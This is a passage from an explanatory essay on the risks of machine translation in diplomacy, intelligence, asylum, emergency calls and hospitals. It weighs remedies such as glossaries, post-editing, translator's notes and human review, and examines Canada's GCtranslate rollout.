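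Analysts and judges are in the opposite position, since they read the translation and not the source. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to theirs in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*. Forty-five people read English machine translations of spoken French and could spend points on a professional translation of any sentence. They earned points if a separate program answered a question about the text correctly, and lost points if it failed because they had left an important error uncorrected.

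With no aid, the program answered 65% of the questions correctly. With errors highlighted, it answered 70% correctly, a gain of 13 answers out of 240. But people tended to order a new translation of anything highlighted, and their average score fell from 47 points to 39. A transcript of the French raised the score to 50. The value of highlights to an intelligence service would depend on how it weighs a linguist's time against the harm a missed error could do. The highlights in the experiment were better than a real tool could provide, because the program that made them had a correct English version.

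Participants with intermediate French learned to spot the software's typical mistakes, while those with only basic French struggled to. People noticed incomplete or unnatural sentences most easily, but current systems produce fewer of those.

Showing users the source text isn't enough either. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 306 people saw source texts beside translations that were either easy to read or more faithful. They rated the faithful versions higher for simple stories, but their ratings showed no reliable difference for difficult literary and philosophical prose, even though the faithful versions still kept more of the content. A diplomatic note is probably closer to the difficult prose.

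### What translation apps show

Very little of this research has reached the public. In June 2026 Han and colleagues wrote that tools for judging whether a translation is safe to use "are not available in generic translation apps". They didn't name any apps, so this is only a rough guide to what Google, DeepL, Microsoft and Apple each display. Google's alternative translations come closest to such a tool, but they offer a choice of wordings without estimating whether any is right.

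Many services rely on a general notice. Japan's Digital Agency warns visitors to its website that the machine translation may not be completely accurate and invites them to report mistakes. NHK's subtitles carried a similar notice. These notices are honest and easy to provide, but they apply equally to every sentence, so they don't help readers decide which sentences to check first.

Without a specific warning, people may believe what they read. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) examined how people tried out the translation feature built into Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social app. Many tested it on codes and symbols, often already knowing the answer. The study warns that success with such puzzles could lead people to overrate the feature. It also warns that people who don't know the other language may accept the feature's output by default, though it did not measure how often they do.

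## What else lowers the risk, and at what cost?

A general notice that a translation may contain mistakes leaves readers to find them. Some precautions don't depend on the software detecting which translations are uncertain, but they take time, which is scarce in a crisis or an overloaded asylum office.

### Plainer wording and agreed names

A Chinese university put up a poster reading 欢迎新老师生前来就餐, which welcomed new and old teachers and students to its dining hall. Written Chinese has no spaces between words. 生 ends the word for "teachers and students" and 前 begins the word for "come", but together they can also mean "before death". According to Wang, ChatGPT's translation invited new teachers to dine "before they pass away", and DeepL's had them dining before they were born. If the university had written 各位老师和同学 ("all teachers and fellow students"), the software would probably have translated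 the invitation correctly.

Controlled wording can make even primitive software useful. For about two decades, until 2001, Canada translated weather bulletins with a rule-based system called MÉTÉO. It worked because forecasters write short, repetitive sentences with a small vocabulary. The same research group also tried to translate aircraft maintenance manuals, which are much more varied, but that project ended in 1981.

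Plain wording takes the writer only a few minutes, but it removes tone along with idioms, and a foreign minister may need the tone. Also, only the author can choose it. An analyst can't ask the people on an intercepted call to speak more simply, and rewriting their words before translating them is already an interpretation.

Organisations can also agree in advance on a list of translations for sensitive names, as NHK could have done with the Senkakus. Somebody has to make the political decisions and keep the list up to date, and the software must not apply it to quotations.

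### Telling the software what a phrase means

Experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Zouhar and colleagues showed that explaining difficult phrases to a translation system can help a great deal. The explanation mostly has to come from a person, because models that wrote their own rules for Zouhar's hard texts still failed on most of those texts.

An agency can store such explanations in a glossary, so that the software receives the right entry whenever a phrase appears, though new slang will still be missing. If a linguist needs 20 minutes to write and check an entry, 2,000 idioms would take about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work. That is practical for a language the agency monitors every day, but less so for one it needs only in an emergency.

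Glossaries can cause errors too. *GCtranslate*, a slide presentation by Public Services and Procurement Canada, gives an example of the Canadian government's translation tool mistakenly translating "Bin" as *poubelle*, a rubbish bin. The slide doesn't explain what "Bin" meant. If it was a surname, a glossary entry could keep it unchanged, but an entry that applied everywhere would also leave "recycling bin" half in English.

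Context about the speaker can help the software tell a threat from a prediction, but it can also bias the translation. If an analyst tells a model that the caller is a suspected militant, the model may be more likely to translate an ambiguous sentence as a threat, and the translation would then seem to confirm the suspicion. As a check, the analyst could request one translation with that label and one without it, and send the call to a linguist if the two differ.

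Giving an AI translator more context also means giving it secrets. *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* (Reevely and Hemmadi, 2025) reports that in 2025 Canada's Translation Bureau, which translates for federal departments, was hurrying to build its own tool because public servants were putting potentially sensitive material into free online services. That tool, GCtranslate, accepts material up to "Protected B", a level that covers sensitive personal and business information but not national security secrets, so an intelligence service would need a separate system.

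### Editing, notes and the original

Some news organisations routinely have people check machine translations. In 2018, La Presse Canadienne, a French-language news agency, developed a system that translates English articles for its journalists. In a 2023 study comparing the raw and edited versions of 148 articles, Poirier and Roy note that the journalists review every translation before publication.

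Post-editing can be faster than translating from scratch, but the editor sees the software's interpretation first and, if it reads well, may never think of another. Bilingual raters in Zouhar and colleagues' study rated Gemini's translations almost as high as human ones until they saw rules describing the difficulties. An editor should therefore read the source passage before the translation, at least where the wording is sensitive, although this saves less time.

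A second linguist can catch what the editor missed. ISO 17100, an international standard for translation services, requires someone other than the translator to compare the translation with the source. If two linguists each catch 80% of serious errors and work independently, 4% get past both. More will get past if the second linguist sees the first one's corrections and trusts them.

Review also takes time. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) strongly recommends that staff consult the Translation Bureau when errors could affect safety, public services or the agency's reputation. A one-day wait for an answer would be fine for a visitor guide but too long for an ultimatum that expires in six hours.

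Whether a check is worth its cost depends on the likely harm from an error. Suppose the chance of a serious error is 1%, and a linguist who charges $100 catches 80% of such errors. The check is then worth paying for if an error would do more than $12,500 of damage (100 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8)). Few errors in press summaries would do that much damage, but many in asylum decisions would if the harm could be measured in money.

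A translator's note can preserve meaning that any single translation would lose. For Xi's 头破血流, a translator could write "will fail completely" and add "The idiom literally means 'head broken and blood flowing'. It is a common way to describe total defeat, but it is more violent than the alternatives." The reader then knows both the ordinary sense and why the choice of words attracted attention. If the translator can't tell what the speaker meant, the note should give both readings instead of only the more likely one.

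A one-sentence translator's note takes little effort to add, but a later summary may leave it out. Readers will stop reading notes if they appear on every second line, so translators should save them for phrases that could change a decision. A language model can draft notes, but it won't write one for an idiom it has misread as literal.

Keeping the original attached to the translation costs almost nothing and makes every later check possible. Because the Afghan woman's Pashto statement still existed, Uma Mirkhail could find that software had changed "I" to "we". In the Kansas search, by contrast, the police kept no record of the Spanish questions. But an attached original doesn't protect anyone if nobody who receives it later can read it or is willing to open it.

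### Settling which text counts

States that sign a treaty in several languages can avoid arguing over which version counts by agreeing that one will prevail. Japan and South Korea's 1965 treaty on basic relations has Japanese, Korean and English versions. All three are authentic, but the English one prevails if they differ.

Parties can still disagree about what a prevailing text means. In the prevailing English text of the treaty between Japan and South Korea, the earlier treaties by which Japan took over Korea are "already null and void". South Korea takes this to mean that they were never valid, while Japan takes it to mean that they were once valid but had since lost their force. A prevailing text preserves the ambiguity the negotiators agreed on, but it takes time to negotiate and favours the side that knows its language better.

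Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a reader presumes that a treaty's terms mean the same in every authentic version, unless one version prevails. If the versions still differ after ordinary interpretation, the reader has to look for the meaning that best reconciles them. That works in a courtroom, but speeches and social media posts rarely have an agreed second text.

A government can check a disputed translation by calling the other side before it acts. It could ask, "We understood your statement to mean that you will fire if our ships enter the strait. Is that correct?" This takes a minute if a channel is open. The caller should state the understanding in plain words, because repeating the disputed idiom would leave its meaning unclear. The other side may give a deliberately vague answer or not pick up, but even silence gives the government information that wasn't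 in the translation.

A similar check might have helped in Portland, Oregon, in April 2011. A Spanish speaker whose wife had trouble breathing called the emergency number and gave his address as 2601 111th Avenue. The human interpreter told the operator 2600 101st Avenue, and the ambulance went there. The woman stopped breathing during the wait and died in hospital three days later. If the interpreter had repeated the address to the husband, he could have corrected it in seconds, but only if the interpreter had made the same mistake in Spanish.

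### When a human has to check

No agency can have a linguist check everything, so staff need a rule they can apply without knowing the language. A workable one is based on whether they can undo the action and whether anyone present can read the source text.

| | Somebody present reads the source language | Nobody present does |
|---|---|---|
| The action is easy to undo | That person checks the phrases the action depends on | Use the translation, label it as machine-made and attach the original |
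| The action is hard to undo | That person reads the original before anyone acts, and a second linguist does too if there is time | Nobody acts until a qualified linguist has read or heard the original |

Having studied the language at school is not enough here. Someone reading the transcript of a Yemeni phone call has to understand Yemeni Arabic, and someone reading a diplomatic warning should know how the government has used the phrase before.

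Waiting a day for a certified translator can also cause irreversible harm. If a translated message seems to announce a bomb in twenty minutes, officials should take the step they would regret least if the translation turned out to be wrong, such as emptying the building, while a linguist checks the message.

If an embassy's morning press summary describes a merely formal speech as "angry", the embassy can usually correct it the next day, so a label and a link to the original are enough. But if a minister wants to answer a phrase in public, somebody should check at least that phrase first. When Albanese replied that Australia "doesn't respond to demands", he was answering English reports of a Chinese phrase that may have been softer.

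When a threat is flagged, officials can post extra guards at a depot based on a machine translation, because that decision is easy to undo. Arresting or killing the speaker is hard or impossible to undo, so a linguist has to hear the recording first, including any laughter and whatever was said just before. Under this rule, the Israeli police would have needed an Arabic speaker to read a man's post before they arrested him over a morning greeting.

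The important time to check the translation of an asylum statement is just before an official relies on its wording. Refusal can lead to deportation, and an appeal may not help someone who is already back in the country they fled. If the official has found a contradiction, a linguist can start with the sentences that contradict each other, and checking those may take only minutes.

That won't catch errors that weaken a claim without contradicting anything. To catch those, an interpreter can read the English statement back to the applicant in their own language before anyone files it. At half a minute per sentence, a 200-sentence statement would take an hour and forty minutes. Only the applicant knows what the statement should mean, but they can correct only what the interpreter conveys, and they may be reluctant to discuss a rape through a stranger.

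### Canada's GCtranslate

Canada's government has applied a similar rule on a large scale. The Translation Bureau built GCtranslate, which translates between English and French, from its own translators' work. It launched the tool in one department in June 2025, extended it to five more organisations that September, and began rolling it out across government on 30 April 2026. By mid-June, the tool had translated over 300 million words, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026).

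The Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, dated May 2026, makes GCtranslate the default AI translator for staff's routine internal text. A professional translator must review "high-impact" translations, such as those for ministers or the public. For everything else, the notice strongly recommends a review but doesn't require one.

Public Services and Procurement Canada asks staff to decide which documents need a professional by considering whether a mistake could endanger someone's health or safety, lead to a lawsuit, damage the government's reputation or violate the Official Languages Act. Its slides list laws, Cabinet papers, speeches and social media posts as risky, and informal emails, personal notes and minutes of internal meetings as appropriate for AI.

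This test is easy to use, but it sorts documents by type, and an internal document can matter as much as a public one. Translating "we may cancel the contract" as "we will" in meeting minutes could lead to an expensive decision before any public document exists. The test also doesn't consider whether the user can read the source. A colleague with no French has to trust a translated email that a bilingual manager could check at a glance.

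In November 2026, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported many translation errors in the tool's first six months. Those six months seem to be counted from the government-wide roll-out, since the tool originally launched more than a year before the article. A large number of errors is hard to judge without knowing how serious they were and how much text the tool had translated. Even an excellent rate of one serious error per million words would produce 300 serious errors in 300 million words.

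User satisfaction, which exceeded 90% in the first department, doesn't show how well the rules work either, because people who can't read French well may be satisfied with a fluent translation that is wrong. To find out, the government would need translators to check a random sample of the texts that nobody reviewed. Under the notice, departments must confirm that they have adopted the tool but don't have to report errors.

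Officials had answered earlier criticism mainly by explaining what the tool is for. In Capital Current's *Federal push toward AI translation threatens French and jobs for public servants*, a spokesperson said the tool complements translators by handling routine documents so that they can concentrate on complex ones. In October 2026, a union protested against a plan to cut 339 Translation Bureau jobs over five years through retirements and resignations. According to The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026), a department spokesman replied that the bureau would keep enough staff for high-quality translation and adjust the plan if demand rose. Both answers came before MobileSyrup's report, and neither addressed how often the tool makes mistakes.

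The union also said that more than 90% of federal translation is from English into French, so French speakers suffer most when quality falls. Kelly Burke, the official languages commissioner, said AI can be useful for translation but a qualified professional has to be involved. The staffing plan could make that harder. During the pilot, one department translated about a million words a day. If a reviser can check 5,000 words a day, reviewing all of it would take 200 people. The government is right not to attempt this, but it still needs enough translators to do the required reviews.

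### Human errors, and no translation at all

Human interpreters make dangerous mistakes too. In New Orleans, a Spanish-speaking man called the emergency number and said he had been shot. He groaned, and his answers seemed inconsistent and didn't reveal where he was. The interpreter told the operator, "He's acting ma'am." Rescuers found him by tracking his phone. He had been shot, but he survived. Software might have mistranslated him, but an ordinary translation app wouldn't have added an opinion about his honesty.

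Interpreters also differ greatly in skill. In 2012 Glenn Flores and colleagues published an analysis of 57 recorded visits by Spanish-speaking families to children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. Of the errors professional interpreters made, 12% could have affected the patient's health, compared with 22% for untrained stand-ins and 20% when there was no interpreter. Professionals with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, compared with 33 for those with less training. So a rule that a human must check a translation is worth little if the checker is an untrained colleague who knows some of the language.

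A fair comparison would have humans and machines translate the same ordinary texts, then have judges who don't know which is which count the errors that could change a decision. Zouhar and colleagues come fairly close, and their raters clearly preferred the human translations to Gemini's once they knew what was difficult about each text. But the researchers chose texts that software translates badly, which favours the humans. The humans also translated with the difficulty in mind, an advantage that an interpreter on a bad phone line doesn't have. The result supports sending hard passages to a good linguist, but doesn't show that an average interpreter beats a current model on an average text.

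Trained humans have other advantages besides a lower error rate. They can ask what a speaker meant, explain their choice of words to a court and lose their certification if they are careless. The New Orleans interpreter had broken protocol and no longer worked for the company that supplied them, according to the company. Different interpreters also tend to make different mistakes, whereas one flaw in a popular app can affect every user who types the same phrase. But a developer can also fix that flaw for everyone at once.

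For many speakers, a qualified human interpreter isn't available. More than thirty million people in Nigeria speak Igbo, but a search of Britain's National Register of Public Service Interpreters found one Igbo interpreter. Other agencies may have more, but a nurse who needs one at night may have to choose between gestures and an app such as Google's or Microsoft's, which both support Igbo.

Having no translation can be deadly. Wang cites a BBC investigation that found interpreting problems contributed to at least 80 cases in England between 2018 and 2022 in which a baby died or suffered a serious brain injury. Such problems can include having no interpreter as well as mistakes by one. If human translation were required but nobody could provide it, these patients would be worse off than with an imperfect app.

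That doesn't justify using the app when a human is available. Wang also describes the inquest into the death of Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old boy in England. A doctor had used Google Translate instead of a telephone interpreter to tell Awaab's mother to take him to hospital if he struggled to breathe again. The coroner concluded that the family should have received clear instructions through an appropriate translator.

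Staff can also prepare for nights when no interpreter is available. A hospital service in Queensland, Australia, gives its wards a card with a pain scale, drawings of the body and phrases such as "blood pressure" and "stand up" in more than thirty languages. A patient can point to where it hurts, even if an app mistranslates the word for it. The card doesn't include Igbo, but an Igbo speaker can still use the drawings.
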